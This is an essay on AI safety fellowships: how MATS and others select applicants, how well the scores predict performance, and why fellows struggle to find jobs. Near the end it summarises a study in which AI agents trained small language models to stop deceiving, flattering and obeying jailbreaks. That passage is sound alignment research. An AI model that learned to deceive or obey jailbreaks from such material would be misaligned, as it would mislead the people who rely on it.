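GovAI, a research organisation that studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI, gives fellows three months to complete a research project with a supervisor. The fellowship accepts early-career people and established professionals who are new to the subject, according to GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025). Fellows usually produce a paper or report. A supervisor who knows what has been tried before is especially valuable in policy research, because a bad proposal can look convincing on paper, whereas technical fellows often learn from a failed experiment that an idea was wrong.

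GovAI now runs fellowships in two countries. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) covers a group that worked from January to April, and its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) covers another that worked from June to August. A Washington group makes sense because much policy work depends on knowing who is drafting a bill, what they are worried about and when they need advice. People learn these things in conversation, and a remote fellow will miss most of them.

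The Horizon Fellowship places people who know about AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in American federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. The host sets and supervises their work. In a congressional office, a fellow might summarise a technical report for a member, prepare questions for a hearing or comment on a draft bill. Little of this work has the fellow's name on it, so a publication list is a poor measure of what they achieved.

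Knowledge of government matters as much as knowledge of AI in these jobs. A plan to make an agency inspect AI models is useless if the agency has no legal power to inspect them or no money to hire inspectors. For its policy track, MATS looks for people who write clearly and are familiar with how governments work, particularly those with experience in national security, cybersecurity, biosecurity, nuclear policy or US-China relations.

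Citizenship is a bigger obstacle in policy than in technical research. Most jobs in American federal agencies are open only to citizens, and so is nearly all work that requires a security clearance. A foreign researcher can come to Berkeley for a fellowship on a J-1 visa, but the visa doesn't make them eligible for those jobs. Think tanks and research organisations are usually more flexible. Some fellows would do better to work on policy in their own country, where they already understand how the government works and can work for it.

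## How applicants are chosen and how well the choice predicts performance

Many AI safety fellowships accept at most 5% of applicants. Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* puts the acceptance rates of many programs between 1 and 5%. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek found many below 3%, though she has not yet published that count. MATS accepted about a third of its applicants in summer 2022 and about 6% in summer 2026. ARENA's eighth round accepted just under 5%. SPAR, which pays no stipend, has room for about a fifth of its applicants.

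Acceptance rates depend on whom a program counts as an applicant. In summer 2025, MATS accepted 4.3% of people who submitted the first form but about 7% of those who completed every stage.

Even so, Żurek found that a few policy fellowships left places empty despite having plenty of applicants. Selectors may have overlooked suitable people, because predicting research performance from an application is hard.

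### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

The most detailed account of selection at any of these programs is an unsigned website, *MATS fellow selection*. An AI system probably did much of the analysis and writing, since the site carries the line "Generated 2026-05-10" and one page cites a CLAUDE.md file, which usually holds instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant. Whoever produced the site seems to have had access to MATS's own records, including applications from five cohorts, mentors' ratings, alumni publications and a 2025 alumni survey.

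MATS does not seem to have confirmed the analysis publicly. Its *Summer 2026* page gives the same program size and describes several stages of admissions, but does not mention machine grading. The website's commentary contradicts its own tables in several places, so the tables are the better guide.

In earlier cohorts, each stream had mostly reviewed its own applicants. For summer 2026, MATS introduced a central review. The numbers come from the page *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

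| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Got a test, an interview or other serious attention | 519 | 24% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The website's summaries give rounder figures: about 600 people reached the mentors and about 120 got offers, which would be an overall offer rate of 5.4%. The larger figure of 804 probably includes people who reached the mentors by routes other than the main score. The 63 people who were ranked by mentors but got no offer went on a waiting list.

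Between the first screen and the mentors, language models graded each application against written rubrics. For empirical research, which three-quarters of applicants chose, the grades went into one formula:

score = 0.50 × (research skills × relevance) + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning + 0.30 × software + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance is 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matches the streams they want, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. The real scores run from 0 to 4, but this example uses a ten-point scale because it is easier to follow. An applicant might score 8 for research skills, 7 for machine learning, 6 for software, 5 for mathematics and 7 for soft skills. The machine learning, software and mathematics scores combine into a technical execution score of 3.5 + 1.8 + 1.0 = 6.3. With directly relevant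 experience, the applicant gets 4.0 for research skills, 2.205 for technical execution and 1.05 for soft skills, a total of 7.26. With adjacent experience, the research part falls to 3.4 and the total to 6.66.

The applicant can't make up the lost 0.6 points through machine learning alone, because that would take 3.4 more points there and only 3 are available. A formula like this makes it harder for a good researcher to enter from another field, even though MATS welcomes people from every background.

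Mentors also want different things, so any single formula is a compromise. According to the summary *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, streams studying the insides of neural networks put most weight on mathematics and research skills, while streams working on controlling untrustworthy models cared more about software and soft skills. Streams testing what models can do leaned slightly towards applicants with lower marks for soft skills.

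Neel Nanda's stream uses a much longer trial and had an earlier application deadline. MATS (2025) planned for about 32 of his applicants to spend five weeks in an online exploration program, and for about eight of them to then join the 12-week program in person. Five weeks of research must show how well someone does research better than any application form, but the other 24 or so would spend more than a month on the trial without getting a place.

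### Did the score match the mentors' choices?

The website measures this with the AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom they did not rank. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and scores that always put ranked applicants ahead would give 1.

The AUC was 0.82 across all 1,683 applicants for empirical research and 0.68 among the 791 whose applications reached mentors. The lower figure is fairer because mentors can't rank people whose applications they never see. Most of those applicants were excluded because of their scores, so the score partly caused the result it seems to predict.

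Dividing the applicants into fifths by score makes the pattern easier to see. The counts below follow from the percentages in *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*

| Score | Applicants | Reached mentors | Ranked | Ranked, as a share of those who reached mentors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 336 | 55 | 3 | 5% |
| Second fifth | 337 | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| Middle fifth | 337 | 105 | 10 | 10% |
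| Fourth fifth | 335 | 194 | 28 | 14% |
| Highest fifth | 338 | 337 | 97 | 29% |

The score clearly identifies a group that mentors prefer to the other applicants. It is much less useful for choosing within that group, where mentors still passed over seven people in ten. About a quarter of applicants in the bottom three-fifths reached mentors, although the commentary says that essentially none did. Some of them came through other research tracks or because a language model had recommended them for a particular stream, so they may have had strengths that the score did not measure.

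MATS also advanced 14 people because they were in the top tenth on a coding test, and mentors ranked five of them (36%). The best comparison is with all empirical applicants who reached mentors, 19% of whom were ranked, but with so few coders the difference could easily be luck. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* instead compares the coders with the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the normal way, none of whom were ranked, and treats the result as a clear success for the coding test. That comparison favours the coders, whose average score was 2.55 out of 4, slightly above the average for everyone who reached mentors, while the lowest scorers averaged 0.06.

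A test of research judgment, in which applicants assess an imaginary research direction, looks more promising. About half of the empirical applicants who reached mentors took it. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that the test matched mentors' choices about as well as the main score did among the same 393 people, with AUCs of 0.63 and 0.62. Applicants' results on the two measures were almost unrelated, so the test probably measures something that the main score leaves out. Mentors ranked 47% of the people in the top grade and 12% of those in the lowest. But they may have known the grades when they chose, which would make the test look better than it is.

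The graders flagged another 24 people for misusing AI tools. Those 24 averaged 64 points, the same as the top grade, and mentors still ranked three of them. MATS bans applicants from using language models unless a particular test allows it. The rule is reasonable but awkward to defend if language models also mark the applications.

### Did it predict how fellows performed?

Mentors rank applicants before any research begins. MATS also asks mentors to rate fellows during the program, and those ratings are closer to what selection should predict.

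In the three cohorts before summer 2026, applicants took the same CodeSignal coding test. Scores predicted admission fairly well, with AUCs between 0.70 and 0.78, but among people who got in, higher scores did not go with noticeably better ratings from mentors later. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02 between scores and ratings, where 1 would mean that both put fellows in exactly the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average across all 198 fellows is about −0.09, with a margin of error of about 0.14 either way.

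The rest of the application predicted mentors' ratings better. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses a statistical model to predict the ratings from coding scores, education and experience. For the two later cohorts, the model also includes human reviewers' marks for qualities such as independence and publication record. The model explained 8% of the variance in ratings (how much they differ from one another) among 57 fellows, 34% among 67 and 26% among 55. At 0%, a model does no better than guessing the average rating for everyone, and at 100% it predicts every rating exactly.

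The website summarizes this as "at most ~25%", but two of its three figures contradict that. Another page, *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, gives sample sizes of 37, 58 and 55 for the same analysis without explaining the difference.

Predictive power among fellows is probably lower than these percentages, because a model with several inputs will always fit some chance patterns. With seven inputs and 55 people, random numbers would explain 13% of the variance on average. The usual adjustment for this lowers the three results to roughly 2%, 26% and 15%. This assumes three inputs for the earliest cohort and seven for the others, the fewest that fit the description.

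Nobody yet knows whether the new machine-graded score predicts performance better, because the analysis was finished before the summer 2026 program had produced any ratings. A stripped-down version tried on earlier fellows explained about 5% of the variance, compared with about 17% for human reviewers' marks. The trial left out most of the rubric, so it was not a fair test of the new score, but it gives no reason other than cost to prefer machine grading.

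The one check from outside MATS comes from a joint stream run by researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, which has its own five-hour engineering test. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of only 0.05 between MATS scores and test results for the 87 applicants who completed the test. The margin of error runs from −0.17 to +0.26, so a modest relationship is possible but a strong one is unlikely in this group. These applicants had already passed several rounds of selection, which makes any correlation look weaker than it would among all applicants.

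### Range restriction

If a program admits only applicants with high scores, their scores differ little and so can't explain much about who does well. This effect, called range restriction, makes scores look less predictive than they are across all applicants.

Let ρ be the correlation between a score and later performance among all applicants, and let k be the spread of scores among those admitted, as a fraction of the spread among all applicants. If the program selects on the score alone, the correlation among those admitted is about

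r = ρk / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²k²)

If ρ is 0.4 and the program takes the top quarter, which roughly halves the spread of scores (k = 0.5), the correlation among those admitted is 0.21. The share of variance explained (the square of the correlation) falls from 16% to under 5%, although the score is as good as before.

Selecting on several qualities at once can distort the result even more. If a program admits weak programmers only when their research record is outstanding, the weak programmers among its fellows will be unusually good researchers. Among the fellows, coding test scores may then show no relation to performance, or even a slightly negative one, although the test helped the program choose good applicants.

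The website recommends that MATS drop its coding test or give it less weight. The evidence supports no longer using the test to choose between applicants who already look strong, but it can't show what would happen if MATS admitted people who can hardly program. A simple pass mark would still make sense for engineering projects.

Range restriction can't explain every weak result. The effective altruism group at Yale found that application scores did not predict how participants in its introductory fellowship turned out. Readers of *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* objected that range restriction could explain this. The group replied that it admitted about 15 people each time. In two terms it had interviewed 37 and 40 people, so the objection had some force, but in the two spring terms it had interviewed only 22 each and admitted most of them. A strong relationship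 between scores and outcomes should have been easier to see in the spring groups.

### The halo effect

The mentors' ratings also have a problem, which is that the four scores they give each fellow are strongly related. Mentors rate skill in the subject, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that the largest common factor accounts for between 60% and 69% of the variation in these ratings in each of four cohorts. If the ratings were unrelated, it would account for little more than a quarter.

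The halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression of someone affects every specific judgment of that person. Saal (1980) describes how Edward Thorndike wrote about it in 1920, and how Harold Rugg then studied ratings of army personnel. Rugg blamed the poor quality of single ratings on people's general attitudes towards their colleagues and subordinates, and concluded that averaging several people's judgments is more accurate.

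Some of the overlap between mentors' four ratings at MATS is probably real, since a person who works hard and learns quickly may do well on all four. But most fellows have one main mentor, so all four ratings can rise because that mentor likes the fellow or because the fellow gets a lucky result. The website also reports only a weak correlation between mentors' ratings and what appear to be the marks for fellows' research plans.

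Unreliable ratings limit how well any application can predict them. If two mentors' independent ratings of the same fellows correlated at 0.5, even a perfect measure of the fellows' true performance would explain only half the variance in one mentor's ratings. An application that explained 20% of the variance would therefore explain 40% as much as a perfect measure could.

Ratings are also a poor way to tell whether selection has improved over time. The average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in four successive cohorts, although MATS had changed its process and competition had generally increased. Those cohorts drew 1,184, 878, 1,454 and 1,296 completed applications, according to *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, and summer 2026 drew 2,210. The fellows may have stayed equally good, but it seems at least as likely that mentors compare them with what they have come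 to expect. People close to the program disagree publicly about whether fellows have got better, partly because some value skill in machine learning and others care more about understanding why AI might be dangerous.

### Medicine and ordinary hiring

Other professions have faced the same problem for longer and have more data. Doctors in the United States compete for residencies, the hospital posts in which they train as specialists. In *A Critical Disconnect* (2020), Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues studied residents at five emergency-medicine programs. For the 213 residents with complete records, they compared those records, including licensing exam scores, medical school grades, honours and a standard letter of evaluation, with supervisors' assessments of 23 skills after the first year of training.

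Almost none of the applicant measures in the study were related to later performance in residency. The clearest link, between one licensing exam and medical knowledge, was tiny. Residents who scored one standard deviation higher on the exam were rated 0.08 points higher for medical knowledge, on a scale that supervisors mark in half-point steps. Even a resident's position on the program's own ranking of applicants did not predict performance. That ranking is the closest thing in the study to a MATS mentor's list, because it reflects interviews and personal judgment as well as grades.

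Burkhardt and colleagues concluded that the current process may not reliably identify the best future residents. Programs apparently can't rank good candidates accurately. Range restriction applies here too, because everyone in the study had finished medical school and won a place. Grades may still separate people who could become emergency doctors from people who couldn't.

The broadest evidence comes from ordinary jobs. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), the psychologist Paul Sackett and three colleagues re-examined decades of hiring research and argued that earlier reviews had overcorrected for range restriction by applying large adjustments to studies that didn't need them. They estimated the correlation between intelligence tests and job performance at 0.31, compared with 0.51 in an influential earlier review. Structured interviews, in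 which every candidate is asked the same planned questions, had the highest correlation, at 0.42. The correlation was 0.33 for work samples and 0.19 for unstructured interviews.

The best of these correlations, squared, means that a structured interview explains about 18% of the variance in performance. The MATS results are ordinary by that standard. Because they come from small samples and combine several kinds of information, they don't show that MATS chooses people better than normal hiring does, but they don't suggest it is unusually bad at it either. The research on hiring suggests that AI safety programs should try using more planned questions and short pieces of real work, marked by someone who doesn't know the rest of the application.

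### After a rejection

Even fairly good selection misses most of the best applicants when places are this scarce. Suppose that applicants' overall ratings in MATS's selection process have a correlation of 0.4 with their later performance, and that both follow a bell curve. Of the 126 applicants who would perform best, only about 25 would get one of the 126 offers. That is still much better than choosing at random, which would find about seven of them. With a correlation of 0.6, the process would find about 40.

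A rejection from one program is weak evidence about a person's ability. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, wrote that many rejected applicants were very proficient researchers or engineers, including some with experience in AI safety. MATS accepted about 15% of applicants when he wrote this, and it must be rejecting more such people now.

About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants to MATS had applied before. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* shows that mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Among people in the empirical track who reached the mentors, the figures were 25.9% and 14.6%. This second gap is large, although the commentary plays it down, and the two groups had nearly the same average score. Mentors evidently saw something in the returning applicants that the score did not capture, perhaps an extra year of experience. But people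 who came close the first time are also more likely to reapply, so the figures don't mean that a typical rejected applicant would more than double their chances by waiting. MATS now has three intakes a year, so applicants can try again sooner.

Applying takes a lot of time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to MATS, 13 of them on forms for particular streams. Another applicant logged 31 hours and had nine interviews in one week, according to *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*. MATS shortened its first form for summer 2026, and most people needed only one or two hours to complete it.

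Pivotal argues that low acceptance rates put people off too easily, since a particular applicant's chances may be much better than average. An application that takes t hours and succeeds with probability p is worth making if a place is worth more than t/p hours of the applicant's time. At 22 hours and 5.7%, the threshold is 386 hours, less than the 480 hours of work in a 12-week program. Time spent on the later stages is more likely to lead to an offer than time spent on the early ones, because about 16% of the people who reached the mentors got one.

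Programs could save everyone time by sharing one application form, one set of references and one coding test. yeedrag found that most fellowships ask similar questions and advises people to write a careful application for MATS and reuse it. Sharing scores as well would be a mistake, because a single bad grade would then keep an applicant out of every program. If programs review applicants separately, one may accept someone whom another wrongly rejected.

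Żurek suggests letting people who narrowly miss one program go straight to the interview at another. The 63 people on MATS's waiting list would be the obvious place to start, because at least one stream wanted each of them. She also thinks programs should tell applicants who met the standard that they were rejected only for lack of space. Rejection emails could list similar programs that are open or about to open. Any program could quickly adopt the two template letters in *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, which direct people to other opportunities and ways to improve.

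Kidd likes the idea of giving rejected applicants individual feedback but calls it "really expensive". At half an hour each, writing to all 2,077 people MATS turned down for summer 2026 would take about 1,040 hours, or half a year of one person's work. Writing only to the 678 who had reached the mentors would take about 340 hours. Writing only to those on the waiting list, who are the most likely to get in somewhere next time, would take 32 hours, which MATS could easily spare.

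Kidd has made a case for a randomised trial at MATS. A lottery could test the selection process as well as the program. MATS could fill five or six of its 120 places by lottery from applicants just below the usual cut-off, and hide their scores from the mentors who rate them. Over several years, this would widen the range of scores among fellows and show whether the cut-off is in the right place.

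## Getting a job after training

AI safety employers complain that they can't fill important jobs, while fellowship graduates often apply for months without an offer. Both can be true because employers mostly want people who can work without supervision, manage others or deal with a government, but most training programs produce junior researchers.

### Too few supervisors

John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in the last three months of 2025. They told him that technical organisations lack senior researchers with time to supervise. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the work falls, so an organisation with money to hire five more people may be unable to supervise five beginners. It looks instead for people who can choose their own direction and work alone, most of whom are already experienced. A few large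 organisations had time to supervise more people but no permission to hire them.

MATS could have nearly as many mentors as fellows in summer 2026 despite the shortage because mentoring is a smaller commitment than employing someone. A MATS mentor typically gives a couple of hours a week for three months and can then stop, while an employer takes someone on for years and has to find them new work whenever a project ends.

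Hiring too few juniors also prolongs the shortage of senior researchers. Suppose an organisation has ten senior researchers who each supervise one junior, and juniors take three years to become senior. If nobody leaves, it will have 20 senior researchers after three years. If it had hired no juniors, it would still have ten, and would have to compete for experienced people with every other employer that made the same choice.

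One commenter in an online discussion about job-seeking blamed the shortage of jobs on a lack of funding, arguing that senior jobs are scarce too, so training people faster wouldn't help. That may be right for small groups that depend on one grant after another, but it can't explain why organisations with funded vacancies leave them unfilled.

Hiring the wrong person is a serious problem when nobody has time to correct their work. Teichman's interviewees therefore put most trust in having worked with a candidate themselves, or in a recommendation from a researcher they knew. They trusted qualifications, interviews and even publications much less. Ordinary academic references were little use to them, because professors tend to call all their students brilliant. Fellowships help people get jobs partly because they let a well-known researcher watch someone work for three months. A good researcher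 who has never worked with anyone in the field can't get that kind of reference.

Even three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. Some interviewees wanted longer trials. Others suggested four-week trials purely for hiring, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce little research. They also wanted mentors to complete a standard evaluation of each fellow's judgment, speed, communication and independence. This would take little effort, but MATS mentors' existing ratings of different qualities tend to be correlated, so employers may not learn much more from a longer form than from a single overall mark.

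Other surveys of employers gave broadly similar results, though they make the bar sound lower. In BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers wanted people who could lead work independently, but would accept a strong record from outside AI safety. Several of the 38 leaders who answered the 80,000 Hours survey thought that, for jobs outside technical research, a BlueDot course or a fellowship could be enough when combined with one to three years of relevant experience, which would still count as junior in many professions.

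All of these organisations have something to gain from their conclusions. BlueDot's article ends by recommending its own course, and Teichman's report by asking for donations to MATS. He calls his findings a synthesis of impressions and doesn't say how many people made each point. The finding that employers have little room for beginners is easier to believe than the idea that fellowships are essential to hiring, because it is much less convenient for MATS.

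### Research and implementation at AI companies

Teichman found that frontier AI companies divide technical safety work between researchers, who test new ideas, and implementation staff, who build the successful ones into products. A change that makes a model refuse more harmful requests must not make it worse at writing code, following instructions or getting facts right.

People can't learn this implementation work properly outside a frontier company, and it usually requires years of software engineering experience. The companies fill most of these jobs with engineers they already employ, who know the systems. Fellows therefore compete mainly for the research jobs, where expertise in a specific area, such as evaluating language models, can help.

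Some research teams separate scientists and engineers much less strictly. Google DeepMind advertises a single role, "member of technical staff", on the team that works on severe risks from advanced AI, and lets people lean towards either science or engineering. Applicants have to find out what a particular team does, because they can't tell from the job title.

### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

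Teichman sorts people into three types from an earlier MATS report, which was based on 31 interviews in the winter and spring of 2024. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. The report's main example is Ethan Perez, the Anthropic researcher who helped MATS develop its research management. Connectors link theory to experiments and start new lines of research, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has done. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but contribute more by managing people and projects or explaining the work to others. MATS puts its own staff in this group.

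| Type | Demand in early 2024 | What employers expected in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterator | First choice of AI companies and small technical organisations | Strong demand now, falling as AI takes over routine experiments |
| Connector | Low, since most small organisations already had a founder with a vision | Most technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years |
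| Amplifier | First choice of technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Growing demand, especially in policy |

Newcomers can most easily get hired as iterators. Someone who codes well can contribute to an existing project almost immediately, and an employer can test their ability. Connectors usually need years of reading and argument before their ideas are worth much. When MATS asked one interviewee in 2024 whether their organisation could use another person with big ideas, the interviewee replied that many such people don't have very good ones. Employers expect to need connectors more than iterators, but a junior researcher has almost no chance of getting hired as a connector.

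These forecasts deserve some caution, and it would be a mistake to plan several years of training around the type employers currently expect to want. In 2024 the interviewees' predictions about future needs differed, and few organisations wanted connectors. When a reader of the later report asked whether anyone had checked how well the earlier one held up, the reply was that MATS had not formally done so, but that the three types still seemed useful and the emphasis was shifting.

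### Vacancies in June 2026

Eight AI safety organisations were advertising 69 jobs on 17 June 2026, according to AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026). Only 6% of the jobs, or about four, were open to early-career applicants, while 46% had senior titles.

A job counted as early-career if its title included a word such as "intern", "fellow", "junior" or "graduate", or if the description asked for no more than two years' experience. Words such as "lead", "head", "principal", "founding" and "manager" marked a job as senior, according to *Method & limitations* (2026). This probably overstates the number of senior jobs a little, since some program managers are quite junior.

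Roughly half of the jobs fell into neither group. An employer advertising for a "research engineer" without stating a minimum level of experience might accept someone who has just finished MATS, or might want ten years' experience. Only 11 of the 69 advertisements gave a minimum number of years, and the median minimum was four. So 6% of the jobs were clearly open to beginners, but the share that a good beginner could have got may be much higher.

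The sample is also narrow. *Coverage roster* (2026) shows that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had 24 of the jobs, the Center for AI Safety had 15 and Apollo Research had 12, together almost three-quarters of the total. Redwood Research, GovAI, Apart Research and Palisade Research are missing because software can't easily read their job listings. Anthropic's listings, which the site analysed separately, had almost the same share of early-career jobs, but most of Anthropic's jobs have nothing to do with safety.

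According to the website, the situation is probably worse for beginners than it appears from advertised jobs, because organisations fill many senior posts without advertising them. But they also hire juniors that way. For example, a fellow whom Anthropic hires at the end of its program may never have answered a public advertisement.

Counting vacancies on a single day also makes senior jobs look more common than they are, because senior jobs take longer to fill. Suppose employers hire ten juniors and ten seniors a year, and a junior vacancy stays open for one month and a senior vacancy for six. Juniors would get half the jobs, but only one in seven of the vacancies open on an average day would be junior. Counting the people these organisations hired over a year would avoid this problem.

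### Another fellowship, or no fellowship

Some people who finish a fellowship without a job do another. A hand count of 647 people who had attended any of nine of the more advanced fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal, found that 139 (21%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one beforehand and 72 had done one afterwards, so 13 had done both. About 20% of ERA's fellows went on to another fellowship, compared with 7% of MATS's. The count included people who were still doing their first fellowship, so the share who eventually do a second must be higher.

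One commenter saw nothing wrong with doing a second fellowship, since some people need three months to change careers and others need six. That makes sense if the second fellowship offers a different mentor or a harder project. But if someone is already good enough for a job and is only waiting for a vacancy, a second fellowship mainly gives them an income, and it takes a place from an applicant who needed the training more.

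People who can't get into any fellowship can choose a risk, find people already working on it and offer them specific help for free. One job-seeker recommended this after spending most of seven months in 2025 applying for jobs and fellowships, then giving up and advising others to stop applying too. Useful work is better evidence of competence than a long application, which teaches people to look competent. Ten applications that each took 22 hours, as yeedrag's MATS application did, would add up to more than five weeks of full-time work.

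The advice fits what Teichman heard about references, because an employer who has seen someone do good work doesn't have to guess how good they are. It has also worked for some people. One volunteer helped maintain a set of online AI safety resources so reliably that the founder put them in charge of the project, and another volunteer elsewhere later got a job at Redwood Research. But nobody in the discussion counted how many volunteers worked for months and got nothing.

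Several readers objected that most people can't afford to work for free. The job-seeker had stayed at the EA Hotel, which gives people free or cheap food and accommodation while they work on projects like these. A person with children or student debt may not be able to do that. One commenter recommended saving enough to last at least six months longer than planned. Others suggested keeping a paid job and spending four to eight hours a week on a project, which seems better advice for almost everyone without substantial savings.

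Unpaid work has other limits. In policy, a volunteer without contacts or experience can do damage by lobbying badly. Volunteers also need someone to check their work, so volunteering does not get around the shortage of supervisors unless the work is easy to check. An offer to fix errors on an organisation's website is therefore better than a vague offer to help with research.

### Jobs outside research

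In 2025 a young applicant argued that AI safety's training programs produce too many researchers and too few people for other work. The applicant had completed a selective fellowship for students about to start university, then spent six months applying to other programs without success. Of more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three were for people who didn't want to do research. The applicant thought that someone just below the standard for a research fellowship might be outstanding at advocacy or government work, but that the field was likely to lose them. Successful researchers often ended up managing people or organisations, which might be only their second-best skill.

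The argument rested on about 30 hours of research and conversations with people in the field, many of whom apparently thought the point was obvious. One experienced hiring manager disagreed with part of it. They would hire a former MATS fellow who had become a research manager over an experienced manager with a business degree, because they could teach a researcher to manage but couldn't give a manager enough technical understanding to decide which research mattered. A former civil servant who now does mathematical research agreed, having once tried to teach technical skills to non-technical staff, who all dropped out.

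This reply works well for research management, but much less well for accounting, events, communications or lobbying. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* similarly reports that organisations can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, but tend to want program managers and field-builders who already know it well. For these roles, they often have to choose between committed juniors and experienced people with little interest in AI safety. Żurek also reports shortages of research managers and grantmakers, with only 30 to 60 grantmakers working on AI safety worldwide.

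Kairos and Constellation reported in 2026 that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants. Vacancies for other roles often attract hundreds of applications, but only zero to five from people who meet the main requirements. They estimate that about seven programs will train around 300 people for non-research work in 2026, compared with 2,000 to 2,500 expected to finish research programs. The larger figure includes part-time programs such as AI Safety Camp and SPAR, so the difference in full-time training is smaller. Kairos and Constellation also run programs for generalists, so they benefit if funders believe that qualified applicants for non-research roles are scarce.

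Interviews from 2026 suggest, however, that experienced professionals can find it hard to enter the field. The two interviewers, who were trying to move into AI safety themselves, spoke to 18 experienced professionals who had tried to do so and seven people who run organisations or help them find staff. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single job. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per hiring round who looked ready for the next stage. A senior professional had gone through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

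It's hard to reconcile 20 promising applicants with Kairos and Constellation's figure of zero to five. Some of the 20 may have been weaker than their applications suggested, and one organisation found that people with impressive operations experience performed surprisingly badly in trials. Employers also disagree about how much applicants need to know about AI safety beforehand. Some think a good senior professional can learn enough in weeks, and one organisation hired somebody with no background in the field who quickly made it much more efficient. An organiser who read this was very sceptical and thought such hires would need a lot of individual mentoring. Employers who insist on deep knowledge of the field will find very few experienced candidates, because hardly anyone has worked in it for long.

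One person with more than 20 years in public health said several people in AI safety had told them that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for the field. Yet Teichman's interviewees said that governance organisations most lack people with direct government experience, and that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how policy gets made. The leaders who answered the 80,000 Hours survey also listed policy experience among the hardest things to find, alongside good chiefs of staff, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understand AI. If the public health worker's experience is common, some employers are turning away people with the government experience that others struggle to find.

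Field-builders may be easier to find than people in AI safety assume. When Żurek wrote that almost no groups of experienced field-builders existed outside the community, a commenter pointed to the environmental, labour and religious movements, which have employed organisers for decades. Żurek replied that such people exist but are hard to find because they share no professional community and rarely use the term "field-building". The commenter has the better argument, since a recruiter could start with the staff lists of large campaigning organisations. Those organisers would still have to learn about AI safety, but they would already know how to run a volunteer network.

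Beginners in operations find it hard to get practice. A failed experiment usually wastes only the researcher's time, but a mistake with payroll or a visa can hurt the whole organisation, so employers hesitate to give this work to someone untested. Kairos and Constellation designed the Generator Residency partly to solve this problem. They planned to take 15 to 30 people from 15 June to 28 August 2026. Residents proposed and ran their own projects, such as a conference, a travel grant scheme or a recruitment system for several small organisations, with advice from experienced generalists. Some could continue for another three months.

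The organisers hope that most residents who want a job will find full-time work within a year of finishing, so the results won't be clear until the summer of 2027. The residency is a sensible experiment because a successful conference gives employers something to judge. It is less useful as training for running an existing organisation, which involves fewer new ideas and more routine work.

### AI and the work of junior researchers

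Some teams Teichman interviewed at frontier AI companies said that in three years AI had completely changed how they worked. They increasingly give AI agents whole software features to build. They said senior engineers use the agents better because they can tell when the code is badly designed, while juniors often accept bad code that someone else has to rewrite. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people who could choose good problems and check what AI systems produce.

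Figures from the wider economy are consistent with this. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement of workers. AI safety is far too small to affect such figures, and junior researchers may fare differently in a fast-growing field. The gap alone also can't show how much of it AI caused.

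In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on work much closer to a junior safety researcher's. They asked agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and obeying jailbreaks. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing and trying out training methods, and sharing their results.

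The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (score after training − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 60% to 90% on a test would get 0.75. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five tests. If a method scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is only 0.40, so the agents couldn't do well by improving on some tests and ignoring another. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

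For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the agents could try a method, see its score and try again, while the humans had one attempt and never saw a result. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150. If 150 equally good methods were each scored with some random error, the highest score would be more than two and a half standard deviations too high. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

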